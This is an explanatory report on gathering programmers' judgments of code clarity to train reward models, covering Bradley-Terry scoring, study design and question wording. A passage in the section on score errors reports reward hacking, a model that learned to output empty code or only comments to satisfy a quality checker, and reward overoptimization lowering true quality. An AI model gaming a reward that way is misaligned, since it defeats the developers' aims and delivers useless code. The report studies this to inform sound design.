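# Collecting programmers' judgments of code clarity to train reward models

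## How a programmer's judgment becomes a training signal

A reward model is a neural network that scores the outputs of another model. Developers use the scores to train that other model to produce higher-scoring outputs. The reward model learns from people, who compare outputs and say which they prefer. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it suits qualities that nobody can reduce to a formula. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that judging is easier than producing. A person can often pick the better of two answers without being able to write it.

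Programmers argue about what makes code clear, yet most of them can look at two functions and say which one they would rather work with. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving code written by language models, reports that these models now write a large share of new code. People still have to read, check and change much of it. In this report, a judge is a programmer who compares or rates code to help train a reward model, a clarity judgment is the view the judge states, and a model judge is a language model that stands in for the programmer.

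### Two functions that do the same thing

Suppose a company keeps its invoices as records with four fields: date, quantity, unit price, and whether the invoice is still unpaid. Someone needs a Python function that adds up what customers owe on invoices dated after some cutoff. Here is a terse version:

```python
def f(d, t):
    return sum(x[1] * x[2] for x in d if x[3] and x[0] > t)
```

And here is a spelled-out version:

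```python
def unpaid_total(invoices, cutoff_date):
    total = 0
    for date, quantity, unit_price, is_unpaid in invoices:
        if is_unpaid and date > cutoff_date:
            total += quantity * unit_price
    return total
```

Both versions return the same number when given the same four-field records. Most programmers would probably call the spelled-out version clearer. Some would object that it takes six lines to do the work of two, and that the terse version with decent names would be better than either. The objection is fair, and it exposes a weakness of the pair. Because the versions differ in names, control structure and length, we can't tell which difference led a judge to pick the spelled-out one.

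### Readability, comprehensibility, maintainability

"Clear" can refer to at least three properties. Readability is how easily a reader can take in the text of the code. Comprehensibility is how easily a reader can work out what the code does and why. Maintainability is how easily programmers can change the code later.

Reading, understanding and modifying code differ enough to need different tests. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (Feitelson, 2021) lists tasks for each level. To test reading, an experimenter can ask people to find where the code uses a certain variable or to point to the most deeply nested construct. To test comprehension, the experimenter can ask them to explain the function in abstract terms or propose a good name for it. A modification task asks them to change the code. A realistic one includes finding where the change belongs,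 which an experimenter cannot test with a single isolated function.

The terse version is fairly easy to read, since it is one expression and anyone who knows Python can see its structure. But it is hard to understand, because `x[3]` doesn't show that the fourth field records non-payment. *Source Code Comprehension* (Wyrich, 2023) makes the general point that a person can read readable code without understanding it, and cites evidence from both code and prose that readability and understandability need not correlate.

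Maintainability can differ from both. If the company adds a fifth field, the currency, at the end of each record, the terse version keeps running unchanged, but the spelled-out version stops with an error because its loop expects exactly four fields. If the company puts the new field at the front instead, a programmer has to correct four index numbers in the terse version but only add one name in the spelled-out version. Which version is easier to maintain therefore depends on future changes, which a judge who only reads the code has to guess.

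The 2021 review *Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility* found that the terms readability, legibility, understandability and comprehensibility overlap in the literature. *How do Developers Improve Code Readability?* (2023) compares rival definitions. One likens readability to syntactic analysis and understandability to semantic analysis, while another defines comprehensibility as the ease of maintaining, testing and modifying code, which is maintainability. In the best-known case, a standard reference on readability, Buse and Weimer asked people to score snippets for "readability" but defined it in their instructions as a judgment of "how easy a block of code is to understand". Feitelson concludes that their experiment came closer to measuring comprehensibility. Anyone who reuses a dataset of "readability" scores should therefore check what question the judges saw, because the title does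 not establish what they scored.

The blurring carries over into reward models. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) trained a family of reward models for code on more than 350,000 pairs, with "readability and maintainability" as one of five criteria. They took many of the pairs from GitHub commits and treated the code after a change as better than the code before it. This provides a lot of data at low cost, but nobody asked a programmer whether the new version was easier to read, understand or change.

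### Why tests cannot supply the signal

Developers can already reward code automatically by running it on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. But both versions of the invoice example pass the same tests, so they earn the same reward and training favors neither. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) criticizes training on test results more generally, because the pass rate doesn't measure maintainability. Paul and colleagues also stress that tests require code that runs on its own. Most real code depends on other code, but a judge only needs to be able to read it.

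The limitation matters more as models improve, because more patches pass the tests and the tests cannot rank the ones that pass. According to Kadam, the leading system had reached 97% by September 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports with tests attached. For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. This figure is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written patches that the projects had merged.

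Maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, such as verbosity or disregard for the project's standards. They also rejected patches that failed to fix the problem or broke other code, so clarity does not explain the whole gap. The patches came from models of mid-2024 to late 2025, which had no chance to revise their work after feedback. Still, the study shows that people responsible for a codebase apply standards that its tests do not check.

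*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tried having a program check those standards instead. For maintainability, it used MyPy, a tool that inspects Python code for missing or inconsistent types without running it. Code with no detected issue received a quality reward of 1, and all other code received 0. Neither version of the invoice function declares any types, so both would receive 0, and the reward would again not reflect the difference that a human reader sees at once. Kadam's own experiments found a similar limitation. When a model received an analyzer's warnings as feedback, its code had fewer issues by the analyzer's count than the best of several attempts, but it did no better on other measures, and a model judge rated it lower for every model in the comparison.

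### From judgments to scores

Programmers' judgments are usually collected as pairwise choices. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as choosing between two pieces of code that answer the same request, optionally according to a given criterion. For the invoice pair, the record might contain the request, the spelled-out version marked "chosen" and the terse version marked "rejected". The alternative is to rate a single piece of code on a scale such as 1 to 5.

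The reward model is typically a language model with its output stage replaced. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from the same course, describes the common design, in which the network takes the request and the code as input and a small added layer turns its internal state at the last token into a single number $r$. The training data doesn't specify the correct $r$ for any function, so training adjusts the network to produce scores that make the judges' choices likely. This requires a rule connecting scores to choices.

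The rule is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It assigns every item $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and sets the probability that a judge chooses $i$ over $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Neural networks produce numbers of either sign, so one writes the strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ then gives

$$P(i \text{ chosen over } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

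where $\sigma$, the sigmoid function, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the spelled-out version scores 1 point more than the terse one, the model predicts that a judge will choose it 73% of the time. Only the difference counts. Scores of 4 and 3 make the same prediction as scores of −10 and −11, so a score on its own does not say that a function is clear, only how it should fare against another.

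Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a chosen piece of code $c$ and a rejected piece $r$, the loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's choice:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r).$$

| Score of chosen code minus score of rejected code | Predicted chance of the judge's choice | Loss |
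|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

A model that ranks the pair in the wrong order has a high loss and receives a strong correction, while one that already ranks it correctly by a wide margin hardly changes. Suppose 100 judges see the invoice pair and 73 choose the spelled-out version. The average loss is lowest when the model gives that choice a probability of 73%, which corresponds to a score difference of $\log(73/27)$, or almost exactly 1. If all 100 agree, the loss keeps falling as the scores move apart, so no finite difference is best. Developers limit this separation by training briefly, often for a single pass through the data, and sometimes by adding a penalty on large scores, as Paul and colleagues did.

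Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". It assumes that all items lie on one scale. If half of the judges prefer short code and the other half prefer descriptive names, they split evenly on the invoice pair, and the model learns a difference of zero. It would learn the same if every judge had found the two versions equally clear and chosen at random.

### From scores to different code

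Once the reward model can score code that no judge has seen, it takes over from the judges. The code-writing model receives a request and produces several answers. The reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers a little more probable and the low-scoring ones a little less. After many thousands of rounds, a request like the one about invoices should more often yield something like the spelled-out version. In symbols, training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximizes

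$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

the average score of its answers $y$ to requests $x$, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ that it started as. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the drift, and $\beta$ sets its price.

A clarity score cannot be the only reward, since a clear function may still compute the wrong total. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends judging correctness by running the code wherever tests exist, and using preference rewards for secondary goals only when the code works. The clarity score would then be used only to compare versions of the invoice function that pass the tests. Yao and colleagues instead used a weighted sum of the two rewards, so a gain in quality can make up for a failed test.

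Errors in the judgments do more damage in training than in a survey. A few wrong clicks in a survey shift the percentages slightly and leave the conclusion unchanged. But training pushes the model toward whatever the score rewards, including mistakes, so even a mild preference among judges for longer or more heavily commented code can lead the model to write that way routinely. When Yao and colleagues rewarded a model only for satisfying an automatic quality checker, it learned to output empty code or only comments, in which the checker could find no faults. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example in which a model produces three outputs with true quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, the worst of them only 2% of the time. The reward ranks the two common outputs correctly but overrates the rare one, so a check on typical outputs would find little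 wrong. Average quality starts at about 0.74. As the penalty for drifting from the original model shrinks, training shifts probability to the rare output, and in the limit average quality falls to 0.4 while the reward is at its highest. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) recounts the same pattern in RLHF experiments, where the learned score kept rising while a stronger reference score peaked and then declined.

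### The decisions a collector faces

Someone collecting clarity judgments must first choose the code, because the reward model can learn only from differences that the judges see. Liu and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each of 309 programming tasks from one model and, for each task, showed judges the two whose text differed most. This makes the contrast visible, but a large difference in text need not be a difference in clarity. The collector then chooses the question. Liu and colleagues asked judges which solution they would use, and a programmer may answer that based on correctness or speed without considering clarity. Finally, the collector decides what form the answers take, including whether judges may declare a tie. Liu and colleagues let judges skip tied pairs.

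The collector next chooses the judges and how many of them will see each item, which largely determines the budget. Liu and colleagues had a team of 18 developers and collected three judgments per pair. The collector also needs a rule for handling disagreement before the answers come in. Liu and colleagues kept only the pairs without conflicting choices, which left 145. This rule gives clean labels for a benchmark, but a reward model trained on them would have no examples of the 73-to-27 splits that could teach it that some differences in clarity are small.

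The collector needs to consider code length and comments while building the pairs, because if they always vary with clarity, no later analysis can fully separate their effects. If the aim is maintainable code, the collector must also decide whether to have some programmers change the code, to check the readers' judgments. Finally, the collector must decide how to test the reward model before using its scores for training. This decision affects collection from the start, because the test needs judgments that the reward model was not trained on.

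## Choosing the code to show and wording the question

### Remove broken code first

Judges who notice a bug will usually vote against the code that contains it, whatever the question was, and the reward model then learns about bugs instead of clarity. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 8,857 comparisons of model answers to programming requests. The judges had worked as software engineers and justified each choice in a sentence or two. Correctness came up in 55.1% of the justifications and verbosity in 38.0%. The judges were asked about overall quality, so they were right to consider correctness, but a reward model trained on their choices as clarity judgments would learn partly about bugs.

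Style instructions in the request cause a similar problem. If a request says "use a loop" and only one version contains a loop, some judges will probably reward obedience rather than clarity. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured whether the code of 31 language models passed tests and whether it followed instructions such as a maximum line length. It compared the results with the models' ratings on the coding part of LMArena, a public site where users vote between model answers. A score combining both measures matched the ratings better than either measure alone. The collector should drop requests with style instructions or keep only pairs in which both versions comply.

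Filtering out incorrect code seems to remove few samples and probably doesn't strip a collection of its hard-to-read code. In *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) had five language models solve 1,735 problems from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises. About 95% of the solutions passed all the tests, and the researchers excluded the rest. They also scored solutions with an automatic readability model and found no significant difference between those that passed and those that failed. Their other 1,000 tasks came from open-source projects and had no tests. When there are no tests, a collector can let the judges flag broken code. Wang and colleagues offered the answer "neither response is valid" and dropped every comparison for which even one judge chose it.

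Two versions can pass the same tests and still behave differently. Suppose one version of the invoice function counted invoices dated exactly on the cutoff and the other did not. Tests without such an invoice would miss the difference, but a careful judge might notice it and vote based on it rather than on clarity. Running both versions on many generated inputs and comparing the outputs catches most of these differences.

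### How much code to show

A single function is the easiest unit to work with because it has a name and a purpose, a collector can often test it, and a judge can read two versions side by side. Ye and colleagues kept functions of 5 to 100 lines, not counting blank lines and comments, because shorter ones are trivial and very long ones introduce other difficulties. But a judge who sees only a function can't tell whether it repeats a helper the project already has or whether it belongs in that file. Judges can see how several methods divide the work if they are shown a class, or see what a code reviewer would see if they are shown a whole change.

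Programmers review whole changes as pull requests, which are proposals to merge a set of edits into a project. The outcomes of these reviews can't simply be reused as clarity judgments, because most rejections happen for other reasons. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) labeled 600 rejected pull requests from coding agents, which are language models that carry out programming tasks on their own. Only 133 failed because of the code itself: 99 broke the build or the tests, 19 were wrong and 15 were incomplete. The study had no category for unclear code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), based on a reading of 717 cases, likewise concludes that the outcome alone is not enough to assess an agent's work.

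Review comments come closer to what a collector wants, but they are hard to interpret. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), 31% of reviewers' comments on human-written code concerned understanding, compared with 17% on agent-written code. Agents may write clearer code, or reviewers may treat agents differently. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites evidence that many agent-written pull requests get no review, and that people who do take part often steer the agent instead of reviewing its code independently. People who are steering an agent have less reason to ask what a line means. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that repository studies offer limited insight into how individual reviewers assess AI-written changes.

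The stated purpose of a change also doesn't establish whether the code got clearer. *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?* (2026) examines 403 pull requests in which agents set out to improve readability. The changes often lowered maintainability and raised complexity, as measured by automatic metrics. These metrics can't replace programmers' judgments, but the result is a reason for caution about labeling the later version of a file as the clearer one, as Paul and colleagues did with many of their pairs.

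A collector who wants judgments of whole changes therefore has to ask for them and keep the changes comparable. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that the median pull request from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, changed 495 lines, far more than the other agents' medians, and that it included comments. The median change by OpenAI's Codex, the agent Devin or a human contained no comment lines. Judges who compared changes from different agents would be comparing size and commenting habits along with clarity. Functions are the better place to start. The collector can then use a smaller set of whole changes, each pair from the same agent and in answer to the same request, to test whether the judgments of functions also hold for whole changes.

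Judges need some context even for a single function. If the file that holds the terse invoice function begins with a list of the four fields in order, judges can quickly tell what `x[3]` means, and the terse version loses much of its disadvantage. Both versions should therefore appear with the same request, data definition and example call. Without this context, judges penalize code for being part of a larger program. The guidelines for *CritiQ* (2025) explicitly required judges, who compared whole Python files, to mark down a file if it was hard to understand without other files.

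Explanations and pull request descriptions are better left out. The answers in Wang and colleagues' data typically contained an explanation as well as code, so a judge could vote for the better explanation. Pull request descriptions could sway judges too, since *Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports that their characteristics are associated with how much reviewers engage and whether they merge the request. The reward model should usually receive exactly what the judges saw. If judges saw the field list and the model does not, it has to learn from choices whose reasons are missing from its input.

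### Sampled pairs and matched pairs

The collector can take two answers sampled from a model, or build two versions that differ in a chosen way. Sampled pairs are more realistic, because the reward model will later have to rank such answers, but the two answers differ in several ways at once. Ye and colleagues had two researchers examine 1,000 pairs, each with one human-written and one model-written solution, and let them assign several problems to the same piece of code. The causes were mostly layout, comments and wording when the human version scored as less readable, and mostly wording and needless complexity when the model's version did. A reward model trained on pairs of human and model code could learn to recognize who wrote the code. Sampling both answers from the model to be trained avoids this.

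A matched pair is two versions of the same code that differ in one feature only. The terse and spelled-out invoice functions differ in several, but a third version, the compact one, separates names from control structure:

```python
def unpaid_total(invoices, cutoff_date):
    return sum(quantity * unit_price
               for date, quantity, unit_price, is_unpaid in invoices
               if is_unpaid and date > cutoff_date)
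```

Comparing the compact version with the terse one tests the effect of names, including field names in place of index numbers. Comparing it with the spelled-out version tests whether judges prefer a loop to a single expression. *How do annotations affect Java code readability?* (2024) applies the same idea to Java annotations, tags that attach information to code. Programmers compared code with and without the tags, and the researchers randomized which version appeared on the left.

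Matched pairs cover only the differences the collector thought of. They are also hard to build, because changing one feature of the code tends to change another. For example, the descriptive names in the compact version also made the code longer. A sensible approach is to take most pairs from the model's output and add a smaller set of matched pairs to find out which features affect programmers' choices.

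### Ordinary and extreme cases

A random sample accurately represents a model's output, but most of that output may be similar. In *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach*, Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues (2024) had 390 programmers label 120 Java programs written by ChatGPT. The researchers had kept only programs that ran and had at most 50 lines. The majority label was "readable" for 93 programs and "unreadable" for 16, while 11 had no clear majority. A model that labeled every program readable would be right on 85% of the 109 programs with a clear majority, without having learned to distinguish readable code from unreadable code.

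Deliberately adding extreme cases gives the reward model more bad code to learn from, but finding them takes some effort because nobody has judged the code yet. Sergeyuk and colleagues used the predictions of four automatic readability models to pick varied examples for interviews. This method takes little effort but is unreliable. When they later compared the four models with the programmers' labels, the best reached a correlation of only 0.325, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and the other three were close to zero. A small pilot with developers is safer. For an experiment described below, eight developers rated five candidate methods, and the researchers then used one easy and one hard method.

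If a collection contains only extremes, judges will agree on nearly every pair, so the model will get few of the split votes that mark small differences. The model's accuracy will also look better than it would on ordinary output. The collector should mark which pairs came from random sampling and report accuracy on those separately.

### Three questions that sound alike

The same person can give different answers to "Which would you use?", "Which is clearer?" and "Which would you rather change next month?" A programmer who needs one figure for a meeting and will delete the code afterwards might use the terse invoice function but still call the spelled-out one clearer. Choosing between the compact and spelled-out versions, the programmer may find the compact one clearer because it reads almost like a definition of the total. But if next month the function must also write a log entry for every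 invoice it counts, the spelled-out version needs only one more line inside the loop, while in the compact version the programmer has to take the expression apart. If the change were an extra condition instead, the two would be about equally easy to edit. A question about future changes should therefore name the change, or each judge will imagine a different one.

Published collections asked programmers different questions. In a study by Santos and Gerosa, described in *Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility*, programmers chose the more readable of two snippets that did the same thing. *CritiQ* asked which file was of "higher quality", and its guidelines favored code that teaches beginners or solves an algorithm problem. Neither criterion has much to do with how easily a colleague could maintain an invoice function. The Java annotation study let judges express a preference separately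 from readability, with answers such as "similar readability, but I prefer Code A".

Instructions can also bias judgments. Wang and colleagues told judges to check that code had sufficient comments and followed established coding styles. *CritiQ* listed proper comments as a mark of quality. Judges who follow such guidelines will tend to favor commented code, and the data can't show whether the comments helped them.

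Sergeyuk and colleagues had a better basis for their list. They interviewed 15 Java developers and drew 12 aspects from the answers, including structure, naming, nesting and length. In the survey, judges rated a program on all 12 before saying whether it was readable, so that everyone would have the same idea of readability. Agreement was still low. Rating the aspects first also probably leads judges to give them extra weight in the overall answer.

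### Mokhova and colleagues' 2,944 pairs

*Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* by Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) is the most direct attempt so far to collect programmers' tastes in code. They built 2,944 pairs of Python snippets, and the two snippets in each pair differ along one of four axes. In a preliminary survey, 25 programmers rated the axes as important on average and said that the right choice depends on the project.

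| Axis | Pairs | How the researchers measured it | Where the pairs came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commenting | 765 | Comment lines divided by all lines | Existing snippet and a model's rewrite |
| Complexity | 1,030 | Growth of running time and memory with input size | Human-written algorithm collections |
| Modularity | 706 | Modules and functions divided by lines | Existing snippet and a model's rewrite |
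| Readability | 442 | Weighted score of surface features | Human-written algorithm collections |

The counts add up to 2,943, one fewer than the stated total. For commenting and modularity, the researchers picked snippets that scored low and had a language model, CodeGemma-7B, write a high-scoring version of each. They reviewed the rewrites by hand and compared their output with that of the originals. About 14% produced different output, which the researchers traced to random test values and formatting, so they kept them all. Within a commenting pair, the share of comment lines differed by 26 percentage points on average.

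The axis names are misleading for someone who wants clarity judgments. "Complexity" means how much computation the code needs, so the largest group of pairs is about efficiency. The readability score combines features such as line length, number of loops and number of comments, with weights that the researchers fitted to automatic measures of style, branching and maintainability. Because the score counts comments, it overlaps with the commenting axis. The researchers also selected readability pairs in which the more readable version was less complex, so a preference for that version could reflect either quality.

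The 73 judges came from the recruitment platform Prolific. They had a background in software engineering and a computer science degree, and they had to pass a test by correctly identifying which code was more commented, modular or complex in all eight pairs. Three judges saw each pair in the study. Even on the readability axis, the question was "Which of these two codes would you most likely choose in your daily work?", with six possible answers from strongly preferring one version to strongly preferring the other.

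On the scale from 0 to 5, two judges of the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average. They differed most on commenting (1.93) and least on readability (1.49). The researchers also collected written reasons for some of the pairs on which judges had only a slight preference. These reasons show how freely judges interpret a question. For one pair judged on complexity, one judge praised a version for its precise comments, while another complained that the same version lacked them.

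Mokhova and colleagues then replaced the judges with language models. They first asked 13 models to choose between two descriptions, such as minimal and extensive commenting, and separately between two code snippets that fit those descriptions. GPT-5 mini chose the snippet that matched its chosen description in only 25% of cases, below the 50% expected by chance. Qwen3-8B's choices matched in 90% of cases, but only because it favored one position. When the researchers swapped the order of the options, it never chose the same version again.

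Five of the models then answered the same question as the judges. Most of them chose the ends of the scale far more often than people did. GPT-5 mini came closest to the overall spread of human answers, but on individual pairs it was 1.85 points away from the judges' average. Qwen3-Coder-30B was 1.25 points away. That figure isn't comparable with the 1.74 points between judges, because it measures distance from an average rather than distance between individual answers. If three judges answer 0, 0 and 5, they differ from each other by 3.3 points on average, but a model that answers 2 is only 0.3 points from their mean. A model can therefore score well on distance from the average by staying near the middle, without predicting any judge's choice. All of the models have since been superseded, so the results are more useful for learning how to run such a comparison than for assessing current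 model judges.

### Did the judges read the code or the label?

Mokhova and colleagues showed judges a label above each snippet describing how it differed from the other, for example that it used minimal commenting. A judge who likes comments could choose from the labels without reading the code. On the readability axis, the label describes the same quality that judges of clarity are supposed to assess.

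Experiments on hints suggest this is a serious risk. In *The Mind Is a Powerful Place*, Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues (2020) showed 43 students three Java methods with a made-up difficulty score beside the code, either 4 or 8 out of 10. Students who saw the 8 rated the methods as much harder, with a total of 20.8 out of 30 against 15.4, but there was no measurable difference between the groups in speed and correctness combined when they answered questions about what the code did.

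In *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions*, Wyrich, Merz and Graziotin (2022) told some of their 256 participants, before showing them a method, that an expert system had rated its difficulty 3 out of 10. They told others 8 and gave the rest no rating. Students who saw the harder of two methods rated its difficulty 4.7 on average after being told 3, 5.3 after being given no rating, and 6.2 after being told 8. The researchers found no sign that professionals were less influenced than students, though only 50 professionals took part.

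These hints stated how hard the code was, whereas a label like "minimal commenting" only describes it, so the effect on Mokhova and colleagues' judges may have been smaller. Judges gave reasons about comments when comparing a complexity pair, which shows that at least some of them considered more than the label, but the design can't show how many did. The researchers tested whether models choose the same way between descriptions and between snippets, but they did not run that test on the judges. They could easily have done so by showing some pairs without labels and a few with the labels swapped, then checking whether the choices followed the code or the label.

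The labels were probably also unnecessary, since the judges had already shown that they could see differences in commenting, modularity and complexity for themselves. A reward model that scores a function on its own is not given the label. If a label decided the judge's choice, the model is trained to predict that choice from code that may not have influenced it.

### A question to use

The following text asks about comprehensibility and suits a pair of functions:

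> Here are two versions of the same function, with the request they were written for, the data they work on and an example call. Both pass the same tests. Imagine that a colleague wrote this function and you are reading it for the first time. Read both versions to the end. Which one makes it easier to work out what the function does and why? Please ignore how fast the code runs and which version you would have written yourself.

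The statement about tests, which must be true, means judges don't have to look for bugs. Wyrich, Merz and Graziotin told their participants much the same. They left understandability undefined because developers disagree about what it means. The text above instead replaces "clear" with a task that every programmer knows. It mentions a colleague because people find code that follows their own habits easy to read. The last sentence excludes speed and personal style, which judges could consider if asked "which would you use?" The text doesn't mention comments, length or names, and nothing reveals whether a person or a model wrote the code.

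If the aim is maintainability, a separate question should follow on another screen, or better, go to other judges, so that the first answer does not color the second:

> Next month you will have to change this function so that it also writes a log entry for every invoice it counts. Which version would you rather start from?

The change should be one that the project might need, and it should vary from pair to pair. If every pair uses the same change, such as adding logging, the reward model learns which code is easy to add logging to rather than which code is clear.

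Before the main collection, a few judges should answer both questions on a few dozen pairs and give a one-sentence reason each time. If the judges mention bugs, the filter let broken code through. If they mention speed or which version they would have written, the wording needs another revision.

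## Pairwise choices, ratings and rankings

The questions at the end of the previous section ask a judge to choose between two versions. A judge could instead rate each version on a scale or rank several versions. The format affects how much a collector learns from an hour of a judge's time, and each format has different weaknesses. Research on code began with ratings, so their weaknesses are the best documented.

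### The early rating datasets

In *Learning a Metric for Code Readability*, Buse and Weimer had 120 students score the same 100 Java snippets, 7.7 lines long on average, from 1 ("less readable") to 5 ("more readable"). The students could skip a snippet but did so only 15 times in 12,000, so people evidently find it easy to give a rating. The meaning of a rating is less clear, because the students had little guidance on what each number stood for. Buse and Weimer therefore counted two students as agreeing about a pair of snippets if both scored the same one higher, whatever the numbers, which in effect treats the ratings as comparisons. On average, a student's ordering of the snippets correlated at 0.55 with the ordering by mean score, where 1 would be the same order and 0 no relation. Showing all students the snippets in the same sequence was a mistake, because if they became stricter or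 more tired as they went on, everyone would have scored the later snippets lower, and averaging cannot correct that.

Dorn, in *A General Software Readability Model*, collected ratings on a much larger scale, using 360 samples of about 10, 30 or 50 lines in Java, Python and CUDA, a language for programming graphics processors. Of the 5,468 people who started, 2,870 rated all 20 of their assigned samples, giving roughly 160 ratings or more per sample. Buse and Weimer's scoring formula, built on short Java snippets, correlated at only 0.31 with the new mean ratings. Judgments also depended on the language. Long lines were the strongest sign of unreadable code in Java but did not appear in the formula Dorn fitted to Python. Anyone collecting judgments for a Python reward model should therefore not rely on judgments of Java.

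For *A Comprehensive Model for Code Readability* (2017), Scalabrino, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues used 200 complete Java methods of 10 to 50 lines, which are closer to the units a collector would use today. They picked the methods from 13,044 candidates to be as varied as possible and invited 30 students to rate all 200. Nine students finished, the quickest in about two hours, or 36 seconds per method.

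These datasets hardly provide an absolute level of readability, though that is the usual argument for using ratings. No judge said where acceptable code begins, so the researchers had to choose a cutoff between readable and unreadable code to train their classifiers. Buse and Weimer put it at a mean score of 3.14, where their scores split into two groups. Scalabrino and colleagues put it at 3.6, the average score for the methods in their dataset. A function with a mean of 3.4 would thus be readable in one dataset and unreadable in the other.

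Individual judges were also inconsistent. For *Personalized Code Readability Assessment*, Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025) drew 384 pairs of ratings from each of these two datasets, with each pair from a single judge, and looked for anything in the code that could explain the ratings. They found nothing for 32% of the pairs from Buse and Weimer and 23% of those from Scalabrino and colleagues. In one case a judge had called one snippet neutral and a very similar one readable. Whether the code explains a pair is partly a matter of opinion, since the two researchers who checked the pairs initially disagreed on 15% of those in the second dataset. Still, a judge who rates dozens of snippets in a row has to remember what a 3 meant at the start, so the ratings are likely to drift somewhat. These errors mostly cancel out with 120 judges per snippet, but not when a collector can afford only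 three.

### How averaging can hide an order that everyone agrees on

Suppose two judges rate the terse, compact and spelled-out versions of the invoice function. Both find the spelled-out version clearest and the terse version least clear, but one is lenient and uses the upper part of the scale, while the other is strict and uses the lower part.

| Version | Lenient judge | Strict judge | Average if both rate all three | Average if each rates only two |
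|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Compact | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Spelled-out | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

If both judges rate everything, the averages preserve the order. But in a large collection, no judge sees everything. In the last column, the lenient judge rated only the terse and compact versions, and the strict judge rated only the compact and spelled-out ones. All three averages are 3, so a reward model trained on them would learn to score the versions as equally clear.

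If the same judges choose the clearer version in each of the same pairs, the lenient judge picks the compact version over the terse one, and the strict judge picks the spelled-out version over the compact one. The Bradley-Terry model then ranks the three versions correctly, because a judge's strictness doesn't affect which of two pieces of code they choose.

Subtracting each judge's average from that judge's ratings would also recover the order here, but this correction assumes that all judges saw code of similar quality. If a judge happened to receive only clear functions, the correction would take away points those functions deserved. Dorn avoided most of this problem by assigning samples at random and collecting well over a hundred ratings for each.

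Averages can mislead even when every judge rates every function. If one judge gives two functions 5 and 1, and two others each give them 3 and 4, the first function wins by 3.67 to 3, although two of the three judges preferred the second. That would be reasonable if the first judge saw an unusually large difference. But if this judge gives everything either a 5 or a 1, the first function wins only because of how that judge uses the scale.

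Rating habits vary a great deal. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 experts to judge Chinese paintings, first by rating them from 1 to 5 and then, after a two-day break, by comparing them in pairs. Individual experts' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One expert gave a 1 or a 5 in 10% of cases, and another did so in 81%. Part of the spread may come from the paintings, since different experts judged different genres. But all of the experts had studied reference paintings for each score and could look at them again while rating.

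### What a choice leaves out

A pairwise choice records which of two functions a programmer finds clearer, but not whether either one is clear. The resulting scores are therefore only relative, and no particular score marks the point below which code is unacceptable. For example, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that its best model, trained on general chat answers, gave scores from −33.5 to about 2.7 on a standard benchmark.

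A small number of ratings can restore the absolute level that pairwise choices leave out. Zhao and colleagues picked three to six paintings per group whose ratings the experts largely agreed on, and used them as fixed points when turning the choices into scores. With the fixed points, two different methods of computing the scores gave results that differed by an average of 0.16 on the five-point scale. Without them, the difference was 0.28, although the two methods still put the paintings in almost the same order. For code, the equivalent would be a few functions that every judge rates and that also appear in some of the pairs.

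Choosing between two items also draws attention to their differences, even unimportant ones. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), which examines model judges, reports that comparison magnifies minor differences such as tone and can produce circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Circular preferences were rare among the painting experts, at 0.1% to 4.5% of triples depending on the expert. The magnifying effect is harder to rule out. A judge who would have rated two functions 4 each, but has to pick one, may choose based on a blank line.

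### Ties and missing midpoints

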